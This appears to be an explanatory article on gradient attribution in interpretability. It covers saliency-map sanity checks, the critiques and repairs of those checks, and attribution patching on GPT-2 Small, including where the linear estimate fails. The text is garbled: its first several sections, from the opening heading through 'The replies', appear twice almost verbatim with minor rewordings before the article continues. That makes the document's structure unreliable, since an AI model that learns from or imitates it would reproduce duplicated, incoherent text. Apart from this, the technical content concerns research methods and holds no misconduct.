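# Gradient attribution in mechanistic interpretability, and the validation problems that came back with it

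## What are attribution methods, and what did the saliency-map sanity checks show?

An attribution method scores how much each part of a particular input, or each part of the neural network itself, contributed to one of the network's outputs. If an image classifier labels a medical scan as malignant, an attribution over the pixels should pick out the region that raised the "malignant" score. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to explain the decisions of machine-learning models, built most of the standard methods during the 2010s, largely for image classifiers. They usually displayed the scores as a picture with the high-scoring pixels lit up, called a saliency map. Many of the methods rely on gradients, the rates of change that training software already computes, so an attribution often takes little more computation than running the model.

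Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what a trained network computes internally, now also use gradient attribution to find the parts of a language model that matter for a given behaviour. Earlier research on saliency maps is relevant to this work because a few simple experiments in 2018 showed that some popular maps barely depended on the model they were supposed to explain.

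### The main formulas

Write $f(x)$ for the output of interest, where the input $x$ has entries $x_1, \dots, x_d$. For a classifier, $f(x)$ is normally the logit of one class, meaning its raw score before the network converts the scores into probabilities. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, define an attribution as a vector with one entry per input feature that divides the credit or blame for the prediction among the features. The simplest candidate is the gradient:

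$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient with respect to $x_i$ is the rate at which the output changes when $x_i$ moves slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. It measures sensitivity, which is not quite the same as contribution. In a linear model, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$, the gradient is the list of weights $w$ for every input, so two different images get the same map.

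Gradient times input brings the actual value back in:

$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

In the linear model, gradient times input gives $w_i x_i$, the amount that feature $i$ adds to the output. In a nonlinear network, it is a first-order estimate of how far the output would fall if $x_i$ dropped to zero. The estimate uses the slope at the current value for the whole distance to zero, so it can be badly wrong if the slope changes along the way. For example, $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ rises to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$, the input is the only cause of the output, but the slope is zero, so both the gradient and gradient times input give the input a score of zero.

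Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan proposed integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), and the method handles this sort of case. It needs a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information. A black image can serve for pictures and a vector of zeros for text. The score is

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

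Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, then multiplies each feature's average by the change in that feature. For $\min(x,1)$ with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path to $x = 2$ and 0 over the second half. The average is one half, and multiplying by 2 gives 1, the function's actual change. In general, the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, researchers approximate the integral with a sum over points along the line.

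The choice of baseline affects the scores. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores exactly zero because $x_i - x'_i = 0$, even if the model relies on that pixel being dark. Sarpong and Commey generalize from such cases, claiming that every attribution method makes assumptions and that a score is meaningful only relative to the reference point, path or other convention used to compute it.

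Relevance propagation starts from the output score and passes it backwards one layer at a time, dividing the score $R_j$ of each unit among that unit's inputs in proportion to what each of them fed in. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, give a basic form of the rule, which amounts to

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{w_{ij} x_i}{\sum_k w_{kj} x_k} \, R_j$$

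The fractions add up to one, so the total stays the same all the way back to the input. Practical versions change the rule, for example by treating positive and negative contributions separately. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Sarpong and Commey note that in a ReLU network without bias terms, one common version of relevance propagation gives the same scores as gradient times input.

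### From pixels to the parts of a transformer

In these formulas, $x_i$ can be any number that the network computes on the way to its output, not just a pixel. This is how researchers came to apply attribution to the internals of language models.

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long vector of numbers. Each layer adds to this vector, and the running total at a token position is called the residual stream. Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, mixes information from those tokens in proportion, and adds the result to the current position's stream. An MLP block works on one position at a time. It maps the stream to a wider layer of units called neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each,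 then maps the result back and adds it to the stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into a logit for every possible next token. Heads, MLP blocks and neurons are all components, meaning parts of the network that a researcher can score or replace.

Mechanistic interpretability aims to find circuits, small subgraphs of a network's components that are claimed to produce a particular behaviour. For example, if a model reliably closes the quotation marks it opens, the circuit might consist of a head that attends to the opening mark and an MLP block, a few layers later, that reads the head's output from the residual stream and raises the logit of the matching closing mark. Anyone who proposes such a circuit has to show that these components produce the behaviour and that the thousands of others do not.

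The direct way to measure a component's effect on the output is to replace its activation with the value from a different run and see how the output changes. This takes a separate run for every component, and a large model has a great many of them. A gradient can estimate all of these effects at once. Attribution patching, the standard shortcut, is essentially gradient times input with the value from the other run, instead of zero, as the baseline. People once used this formula to highlight pixels in images, and it now helps researchers decide which parts of a network to study, so it matters how well it did when people first tested it.

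### An edge detector as competition

For several years people judged saliency maps mostly by looking at them. If the classifier answered "bird" and the map highlighted the outline of the bird, the map seemed right. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo, Justin Gilmer and colleagues showed how weak this evidence is by comparing saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no training data and no model, so it cannot explain any model's decision, yet its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. A person who knows that the picture shows a bird will read an outline of the bird as evidence about the classifier, even if the classifier had nothing to do with it.

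Adebayo and colleagues then used two experiments to test saliency maps instead of judging them by eye. In one, they overwrote some of a trained network's weights with random numbers, recomputed the saliency map and compared it with the original. In the cascading version, they randomised the layer nearest the output, then the next one down as well, and so on until the whole network was random. In the independent version, they randomised a single layer at a time and left the others as trained. They mainly tested Inception v3, an image classifier whose top five guesses included the right answer about 94% of the time on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They randomised it in 17 steps, and repeated the experiment on small networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes).

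The other experiment uses a network trained on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 3 may be labelled 7 and the images have no relation to their labels. Training continues until the network correctly predicts more than 95% of the shuffled training labels. It does this by memorising the examples, and on new images it does no better than chance. If a saliency map reflects what a model has learned about the relation between images and labels, this network's map should differ from that of a network trained on the true labels.

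Both experiments require a measure of how similar two maps are. Adebayo and colleagues used the Spearman rank correlation, which compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels. They computed it once with signed scores and once with absolute values, a choice that turned out to matter a good deal. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard measure of whether two images look alike patch by patch, and a correlation between summaries of the edge directions in the two maps.

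### Which methods passed

Plain gradients and GradCAM both passed, because their maps changed when the weights did. GradCAM works at the last convolutional layer of an image network. It uses the average gradient of the class score to weight that layer's feature maps, adds them up and keeps the positive part, which gives a coarse heat map.

Guided Backprop failed the sanity checks. It computes the gradient backwards through the network but discards every negative value at each ReLU, which produces crisp pictures. These pictures hardly changed as Adebayo and colleagues randomized the upper layers, even though the network's predictions had become useless. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies a Guided Backprop map by a GradCAM map, also failed. Other researchers found in the same year that Guided Backprop gives almost the same picture for every class, so it can hardly explain why the network chose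 one class over another.

Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. The bird was still recognisable in their maps after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised, and SSIM and the rank correlation on absolute values also showed that the maps were similar. But the signed rank correlation dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Roughly the same pixels had large scores, but their signs no longer matched the original ones, so a pixel that had counted for "bird" might now count against it. A heat map of absolute values doesn't show this change.

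These maps kept their appearance because both methods multiply gradients by the input, or by its difference from a baseline, and the input is a picture of a bird. For a linear model with random weights, the gradient is white noise, and multiplying it by the image gives a noisy version of the image. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) later measured this effect in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*. They confirmed that the multiplication carries the structure of the input into the map, so the maps look similar whatever the model's parameters are.

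Adebayo and colleagues used a very small network to explain why edges appear in gradient maps even when the weights are random. The network has one 3×3 convolutional filter, a ReLU, and a sum over all positions, so the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLU units are switched on. Inside a uniform patch of the image, that pattern is the same everywhere and the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern changes and so does the gradient. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes the same effect in the published figures for SmoothGrad, a method that averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. SmoothGrad passes the check, but after randomisation its map looks like the output of a noisy edge detector and never quite becomes pure noise.

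Two slightly older papers had found other weaknesses. Kindermans and colleagues added a constant to every input and adjusted the first layer's biases to cancel it. The network's outputs and gradients did not change, but gradient times input, basic relevance propagation and integrated gradients with a zero baseline all gave different maps. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed that changes to a photograph too small to notice could move its saliency map onto quite different parts of the picture without changing the predicted label.

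### The replies

The 2018 results led some researchers to reject whole families of methods and others to scrutinize the test. Sundararajan and Taly quickly replied that the sign of an attribution carries meaning, and that integrated gradients pass the parameter test when the signs are kept. Adebayo and colleagues' own signed correlations support this. I think the two sides mostly agree on the facts here but disagree about whether a heat map without signs represents the method fairly.

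## What are attribution methods, and what did the saliency-map sanity checks show?

An attribution method scores how much each part of a neural network's input, or each part of the network itself, contributed to a particular output. If an image classifier labels a medical scan as malignant, an attribution over the pixels should highlight the region that raised the "malignant" score. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to explain the decisions of machine-learning models, developed most of the standard methods during the 2010s, largely for image classifiers. They usually displayed the scores as a picture with the high-scoring pixels lit up, called a saliency map. Many of the methods use gradients, the rates of change that training software computes anyway, so an attribution often takes little more computation than running the model.

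Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what a trained network computes internally, now also use gradient attribution to find the parts of a language model that matter for a given behaviour. Earlier experience with saliency maps is relevant to this work because in 2018 a few simple experiments showed that some popular maps barely depended on the model they were meant to explain.

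### The main formulas

Write $f(x)$ for the output of interest, where the input $x$ has entries $x_1, \dots, x_d$. For a classifier, $f(x)$ is normally the logit of one class, meaning its raw score before the network converts the scores into probabilities. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, define an attribution as a vector with one entry per input feature that divides the credit or blame for the prediction among the features. The simplest candidate is the gradient:

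$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The $i$-th entry of the gradient is the rate at which the output changes when $x_i$ changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. It measures how sensitive the output is to $x_i$, which is not quite the same as how much $x_i$ contributes to the output. In a linear model, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$, the gradient is the list of weights $w$ for every input, so two different images get the same map.

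Gradient times input brings the actual value back in:

$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

In the linear model, gradient times input gives $w_i x_i$, exactly the amount that feature $i$ adds to the output. In a nonlinear network, it is a first-order estimate of how far the output would fall if $x_i$ dropped to zero. The estimate uses the slope at the current value for the whole distance to zero, so it can be badly wrong if the slope changes along the way. For example, $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ rises to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$, the input is the only cause of the output, but the slope is zero, so both the gradient and gradient times input give the input a score of zero.

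Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan proposed integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), and the method handles this sort of case. It needs a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information. A black image can serve for pictures and a vector of zeros for text. The score is

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

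Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies by the difference between the two. For $\min(x,1)$ with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is one half. Multiplying by 2 gives 1, which is the right answer. The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, researchers approximate the integral with a sum over points along the line.

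The choice of baseline affects the scores. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores exactly zero, since $x_i - x'_i = 0$, even if the model relies on that pixel being dark. Sarpong and Commey generalize from such cases, claiming that every attribution method makes assumptions and that a score is meaningful only relative to the reference point, path or other convention behind it.

Relevance propagation starts from the output score and passes it backwards one layer at a time, dividing the score $R_j$ of each unit among that unit's inputs in proportion to what each of them fed in. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, give a basic form of the rule, which amounts to

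$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{w_{ij} x_i}{\sum_k w_{kj} x_k} \, R_j$$

The fractions add up to one, so the total stays the same as it is passed back to the input. Practical versions change the rule, for example by treating positive and negative contributions separately. Sarpong and Commey note that one common version of relevance propagation gives the same scores as gradient times input in a ReLU network without bias terms. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero.

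### From pixels to the parts of a transformer

In these formulas, $x_i$ can be any number the network computes on the way to its output, not just a pixel. This is how researchers came to apply attribution to the internals of language models.

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long vector of numbers. Each layer adds something to this vector, and the running total at a token's position is called the residual stream. The additions come from attention heads and MLP blocks. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, mixes information from those tokens in proportion, and adds the result to the current position's stream. An MLP block works on one position at a time. It maps the stream to a wider layer of units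 called neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each neuron, and maps the result back. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into a logit for every possible next token. Heads, MLP blocks and neurons are called components, meaning parts of the network that a researcher can score or replace.

Mechanistic interpretability aims to find the circuits that produce a behaviour. A circuit is a small subgraph of the network's components that is claimed to carry out that behaviour. For example, suppose a model reliably closes the quotation marks it opens. The circuit might include an attention head that attends to the opening mark and, a few layers later, an MLP block that reads the head's output from the residual stream and raises the logit of the matching closing mark. Anyone who proposes such a circuit has to show that these components produce the behaviour and that the thousands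 of others do not.

The direct way to measure a component's effect on the output is to replace its activation with a value from a different run and see how the output changes. This takes a separate run for every component, and a large model has an enormous number of them. A gradient gives an estimate for all of them at once. Attribution patching, the standard shortcut, is in essence gradient times input, with the value from the other run replacing zero as the baseline. Researchers once used gradient times input to highlight pixels in images, and it now helps them decide which parts of a network to study, so it matters how well it did when people first tested it.

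### An edge detector as competition

For several years people judged saliency maps mostly by looking at them. If the classifier answered "bird" and the map highlighted the bird's outline, the map seemed right. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo, Justin Gilmer and colleagues showed how weak this evidence is by comparing saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no training data and no model, so it cannot explain any model's decision, yet its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. A person who knows that the picture shows a bird will read an outline of the bird as evidence about the classifier, whether or not the outline depends on the classifier.

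Adebayo and colleagues then used two experiments instead of judging saliency maps by eye. In one, they overwrote some of a trained network's weights with random numbers, computed the saliency map again and compared it with the original. In the cascading version, they randomised the layer nearest the output, then the next one down as well, and so on until the whole network was random. In the independent version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained. They mainly tested Inception v3, an image classifier whose top five guesses included the right answer about 94% of the time on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They randomised it in 17 steps, and repeated the experiment on small networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes).

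The other experiment shuffles the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 may carry the label 7 and there is no longer any relation between images and labels to learn. A network is then trained on this data until it gets more than 95% of the training set right. It has memorised its examples and does no better than chance on new images. If a saliency map reflects what a model has learned about the link between images and labels, the map from this network should differ from that of a network trained on the correct labels.

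Both experiments need a measure of how similar two maps are. Adebayo and colleagues used the Spearman rank correlation, which compares how two maps rank the pixels. They computed it once with the signs of the scores and once on absolute values only, a choice that turned out to matter a good deal. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard measure of whether two images look alike patch by patch, and a correlation between summaries of the edge directions in the two maps.

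### Which methods passed

Plain gradients and GradCAM both passed, because their maps changed when the weights did. GradCAM works at the last convolutional layer of an image network. It weights each of that layer's feature maps by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part, which gives a coarse heat map.

Guided Backprop failed because its maps hardly changed as Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network's upper layers, even though the network's predictions were useless by then. The method computes the gradient backwards through the network but discards every negative value at each ReLU, which gives very crisp maps. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies a Guided Backprop map by a GradCAM map, also failed. Other researchers found in the same year that Guided Backprop gives almost the same map for every class, so it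 can hardly explain why the network chose one class over another.

Gradient times input and integrated gradients fell in between. The bird was still recognisable in their maps after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised, and the maps also stayed similar by SSIM and by rank correlation of absolute values. But the signed rank correlation dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Roughly the same pixels still had large scores, but the signs of those scores had changed for many of them. A pixel that had counted for "bird" might now count against it, which a heat map of absolute values would not show.

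These maps kept their appearance because both methods multiply gradients by the input, or by its difference from a baseline, and the input is a picture of a bird. For a linear model with random weights, the gradient is white noise, but multiplying it by the image gives a noisy version of the image. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) later measured the effect and found that the multiplication carries the structure of the input into the map, so the results look similar whatever the model's parameters are.

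Adebayo and colleagues explained the edges by analysing a very small network with one 3×3 convolutional filter, a ReLU, and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the ReLU units at that pixel and its eight neighbours are active. This pattern is the same throughout a uniform patch of the image, so the gradient is constant there, but both change at an edge. Random weights are enough to produce this effect. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes a similar effect in the published images for SmoothGrad, a method that averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. SmoothGrad passes the check, but under randomisation its map turns into a noisy edge detector and never quite becomes pure noise.

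Two slightly older papers had already found other weaknesses. Kindermans and colleagues added a constant to every input and adjusted the first layer's biases to cancel it. The network's outputs and gradients did not change, but gradient times input, basic relevance propagation and integrated gradients with a zero baseline all gave different maps. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) made changes to photographs that were too small to notice. The predicted labels stayed the same, but the saliency maps moved to quite different parts of the picture.

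### The replies

The 2018 results led some researchers to dismiss whole families of methods and others to scrutinize the test itself. Sundararajan and Taly soon replied that integrated gradients pass the parameter test if the attributions keep their signs. Adebayo and colleagues' own signed correlations are consistent with this, so the two sides largely agree on the facts but disagree about whether a heat map without signs fairly represents the method.

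Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), objected to the choice of task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a map of the edges and a map of the evidence highlight the same strokes. The image can therefore cause a trained network and a random one to give similar maps, even when the method responds to the parameters. In a modified version of the test, plain gradients and Guided Backprop both passed. Kokhlikyan and colleagues ran the checks on text classifiers and found that the conclusions about images did not carry over directly.

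The most thorough critique starts from a conflict between the randomisation test and the occlusion test, which covers the regions that an attribution scores highest and measures how fast the class score falls. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) ran the occlusion test on three networks with 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replacing the 30 highest-scoring patches in each with blurred copies. Guided Backprop and several versions of relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The randomisation test had ranked these methods in roughly the opposite order.

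Part of the trouble lies in the similarity measure. For two maps $A$ and $B$, SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the maps have nothing to do with each other, the covariance is zero and the whole factor is close to zero. A procedure that ignores the model and prints fresh random noise every time will therefore get about the best score there is. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave statistically a lot like noise, which gives them a head start that has nothing to do with how well they explain the model.

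The other part comes from randomising from the top down. Binder and colleagues write the network as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower part, still trained, and $g$ is the upper part, now random. If $\phi$ does not respond to some region of the image, then $g(\phi(x))$ cannot either, whatever $g$ is, so an accurate attribution must still give that region a score near zero. When they randomised everything above layer 12 of an image classifier, relevance propagation still highlighted the outline of a fish but not the lake and grass.

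Randomising a layer can also leave some of a network's computation intact for two other reasons. Many networks have skip connections, which carry a signal around a layer unchanged. In one such network, the logits after a layer was randomised were still clearly correlated with the original logits. Large activations also tend to stay important under random weights. Binder and colleagues prove a formula for the chance that a group of small activations contributes more than a group of large ones, and for two groups of equal size whose activations differ tenfold, the chance is about 3%. So a map that changes less than another may correctly reflect a smaller change in the computation.

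These objections only partly defend the methods that failed. Several of the critics helped invent relevance propagation, which stood to do badly in a ranking by randomisation, but anyone can check their point about noise with a random number generator. Their argument about lower layers is more limited. It concerns how fast a map should change as the cascade moves down, and it weakens as more layers are randomised, until no trained $\phi$ remains to support it. The occlusion test is imperfect too, as Binder and colleagues admit, because a half-blurred photograph is unlike anything the network saw in training. They do not dispute that changing the parameters should change the explanation, but they advise using the randomisation test only as a pass-or-fail check and never to rank methods by score.

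Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test instead. One version reduces noise by averaging each map over 50 slightly perturbed copies of the image before comparing the trained network with the randomised one. Scores fell most for gradient-based methods and barely changed for Guided Backprop. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so this kind of noise explains some, but not most, of the differences found in 2018.

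Their other version drops the comparison between two maps altogether. It computes the entropy $\xi$ of a map, a measure of how widely the scores spread over a histogram, before and after randomising the entire network:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map and $\hat e$ is the map from the random network. The assumption is that a random network has nothing orderly to explain, so its map should be more disordered and $q$ should be positive. This version ranked the methods very differently from the original version, and Guided Backprop now ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad.

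The repairs are only partial. Hedström and colleagues included a fake method that assigns scores at random. It should always rank last, but in some settings it narrowly outranked GradCAM, SmoothGrad or a version of relevance propagation. They also measured how reliable the tests themselves were, since a reliable test should give stable results under minor disturbances and different results under severe ones. The original test was not the most reliable version in any of 16 settings, but the improvement was modest, and the best version in each setting scored only between about 0.55 and 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1.

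Every attribution method that Hedström and colleagues examined changed to some degree when they randomised the model, so all of them pass a test of whether the map depends on the parameters at all. This is compatible with the 2018 sanity-check results, because Guided Backprop maps hardly respond to randomising the upper layers of a network but do respond to randomising all the weights.

### Why a pass is necessary and not sufficient

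A method whose output stays the same when the model changes cannot describe what the model has learned. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* therefore treats the parameter test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. The replies qualify what counts as staying the same, but they do not dispute this reasoning.

The sanity checks are easy to pass. Random noise passes, and so does the plain gradient, which can give a score of zero to the only cause of an output. A small adjustment can also turn a fail into a pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) describes one called competition among labels, which computes the map for every label and sets a pixel's score to zero where the chosen label does not win the comparison. With this change, both gradient times input and relevance propagation pass the 2018 checks. The adjustment may well improve the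 maps, since it removes pixels that count equally for every label, but passing the checks does not show that it does. An explanation needs to be sensitive to the model, but other tests, such as occlusion, are needed to determine whether the model used the highlighted pixels.

The same procedure can be used beyond images. A researcher picks something the explanation ought to depend on, such as the model's weights or training labels, replaces it with a random version of the same shape, and reruns the whole analysis to see whether the explanation changes. If it doesn't, whatever made the explanation convincing must have come from somewhere else, perhaps the input, the architecture or the explanation method. Researchers need to choose carefully what to randomise, because a partly randomised model may still behave much as it did, and which measure to use, because noise can score well on some measures.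 Methods that involve their own training also have more parts to randomise. For example, sparse autoencoders are networks trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units out of a large dictionary, and researchers have tested them by randomising the language model in some experiments and parts of the autoencoder in others.

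## How does attribution patching estimate the effect of an intervention?

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the result of activation patching, an experiment in which a researcher replaces one activation inside a network and measures how the output changes. Activation patching gives a definite number for each component, so researchers can run it to measure the error in the gradient estimate. Saliency maps for images can't be checked this way because nobody knows what the correct map looks like.

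### Activation patching with John and Mary

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* explains both methods with the indirect-object task, a common test case in mechanistic interpretability. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which a good model continues with "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", so the right answer becomes "John". The score is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The model is GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

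The researcher first runs the model on the clean prompt and stores every activation. The researcher then runs the model on the corrupted prompt, but replaces one activation, such as the output of one attention head, with its stored clean value, and the later layers compute from the new value. If this change moves the logit difference most of the way from "John" to "Mary", that head's output carries information about who gave the bag.

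The two prompts are nearly identical so that patching leaves the computation they share unchanged. That shared computation includes steps the model needs to answer either prompt, which are identifying the text as English, predicting that a name comes next, and identifying which names are available. The logit difference also cancels anything that raises both names' logits equally. The experiment therefore cannot show how the model predicts that a name comes next.

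Nanda patched the whole residual stream at one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, patching had an effect only at the third name, the one word that differs between the two prompts. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the last position, where the model makes its prediction, without passing through the words in between.

Patching clean activations into a corrupted run shows which of them are sufficient to restore the answer. Patching can also go the other way, with corrupted activations put into a clean run, which shows which ones are necessary. The two directions can give very different results. If either of two heads can produce the answer alone, restoring one is enough to recover it, but corrupting one changes nothing. If the model needs both heads, restoring only one has no effect, and corrupting either one makes the model lose the answer.

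In both directions, each patch takes its own forward pass, which is one run of the model from input to output. That is practical for the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. But for a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position in *AtP*.

### From a patch to a gradient

Let $M(a)$ be the score on the corrupted prompt when the chosen activation has the value $a$ and the later layers compute as usual. The activation is $a_{\text{cor}}$ on the corrupted prompt and $a_{\text{cl}}$ on the clean one. Activation patching measures

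$$\Delta = M(a_{\text{cl}}) - M(a_{\text{cor}})$$

Nanda's idea is to treat the patch as a small change and replace $M$ with its tangent at the corrupted value:

$$M(a) \approx M(a_{\text{cor}}) + (a - a_{\text{cor}}) \cdot \nabla M(a_{\text{cor}})$$

Setting $a = a_{\text{cl}}$ and subtracting $M(a_{\text{cor}})$ gives the attribution-patching estimate:

$$\hat\Delta = (a_{\text{cl}} - a_{\text{cor}}) \cdot \nabla M(a_{\text{cor}})$$

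An activation is usually a vector, so the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up the products.

Apart from its sign, this estimate is gradient times input with the clean activation as the baseline instead of zero. For a general baseline $x'$, gradient times input is $(x - x')\,\partial f/\partial x$. Here $x$ is the corrupted activation and $x'$ is the clean one. The sign is reversed in attribution patching because it estimates the change in $f$ from moving $x$ to $x'$, while gradient times input estimates the contribution of $x$ differing from $x'$. Unlike integrated gradients, attribution patching uses only the gradient at $x$.

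The clean activation is a better baseline than zero in one respect, because the network produces it on a very similar prompt. But the scores still depend on which pair of prompts the researcher chooses.

The estimate needs one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass on the corrupted prompt, which computes the gradients for every activation at once. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes. Nanda compares this with patching every head at every position in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 25 heads. A prompt of 100 tokens would require 120,000 patches, so attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster. Nanda concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a sensible researcher would first patch each head at all positions together and then look more closely at the heads that matter.

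Linearity also makes scores easy to add within a layer. A head's score is the sum of its scores at each position, and the score of the layer's attention output is the sum of its heads' scores. The scores of heads in different layers do not add up in this way, because an earlier head can change what a later one does.

### Where the estimate worked in GPT-2 Small

Nanda tested the estimate on the indirect-object task, for which other researchers had already found a circuit. It was close to the true effects for the outputs and internal activations of attention heads, and it recovered the broad outline of the circuit. It was also good for the outputs of whole attention layers and of MLP layers after the first, but bad for the first MLP layer and the residual stream.

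Attribution patching failed on the residual stream even near the end of the network, where Nanda had expected it to work almost perfectly. The most likely cause is layer normalisation, which rescales the stream to a fixed length before each block. Suppose the stream has only two entries, a patch changes it from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the rest of the network just divides by the length. The true output after the patch is (0, 1). But the gradient is zero along the vector's original direction, so the linear estimate misses the drop in the first entry and gives (1, 1). Patching a single head's output mostly avoids this problem, because that output is a small part of the stream and hardly affects its length or direction.

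One remedy is to treat the length as a constant, which gives exactly the right answer in this example. Kramár and colleagues analysed the same kind of toy model and found that it generally helps when the two vectors are more than 60 degrees apart but often makes things worse when they are closer.

Attribution patching probably fails at the first MLP for a different reason. In GPT-2 Small, this layer seems to act as an extension of the table that turns tokens into vectors. Because tokens are discrete, we have little reason to expect the points on a straight line between the vectors for "John" and "Mary" to represent anything meaningful.

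Nanda presents attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses, not to confirm them. A researcher can test the highest-scoring components with real patches and discard any that don't matter. But components that wrongly score near zero won't be tested, so missed components are worse than false alarms. Much of the later research is about how to avoid missing them.

### Two small examples of the error

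If $M(a) = \max(0, a - 1)$ and the patch changes $a$ from 0 to 3, the score rises from 0 to 2, so the true effect is 2. The slope at $a = 0$ is zero, so attribution patching estimates the effect as $3 \times 0 = 0$ and misses the component. Gradient times input has the same weakness with $\min(x, 1)$.

If $M(a) = a^2$ and the patch changes $a$ from 1 to 2, the true effect is $4 - 1 = 3$. The slope at 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2. The missing 1 is the second-order term of the Taylor series, which is half the second derivative times the square of the change, or $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 1^2 = 1$. Adding this term, which uses the curvature at the starting point, makes the estimate exact here. It would not help with the first function, which has no curvature at 0 either.

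### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for important components that attribution patching misses and found two common causes of these misses. They patched corrupted activations into the clean run, so they took the gradient on the clean prompt.

The first cause resembles the flat function above. An attention head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier position, and a function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights between 0 and 1. If only one key changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. If the patch raises a score from −6 to 3 on this curve, the weight rises from 0.002 to 0.95, but extrapolating from the slope at the start gives a rise of only about 0.02.

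Kramár and colleagues fix this by calculating the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after it. They recompute the attention weights with the patched query or key, then multiply the change in the weights by the gradient with respect to them. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. In their main example, this fix accounted for most of the improvement on attention components.

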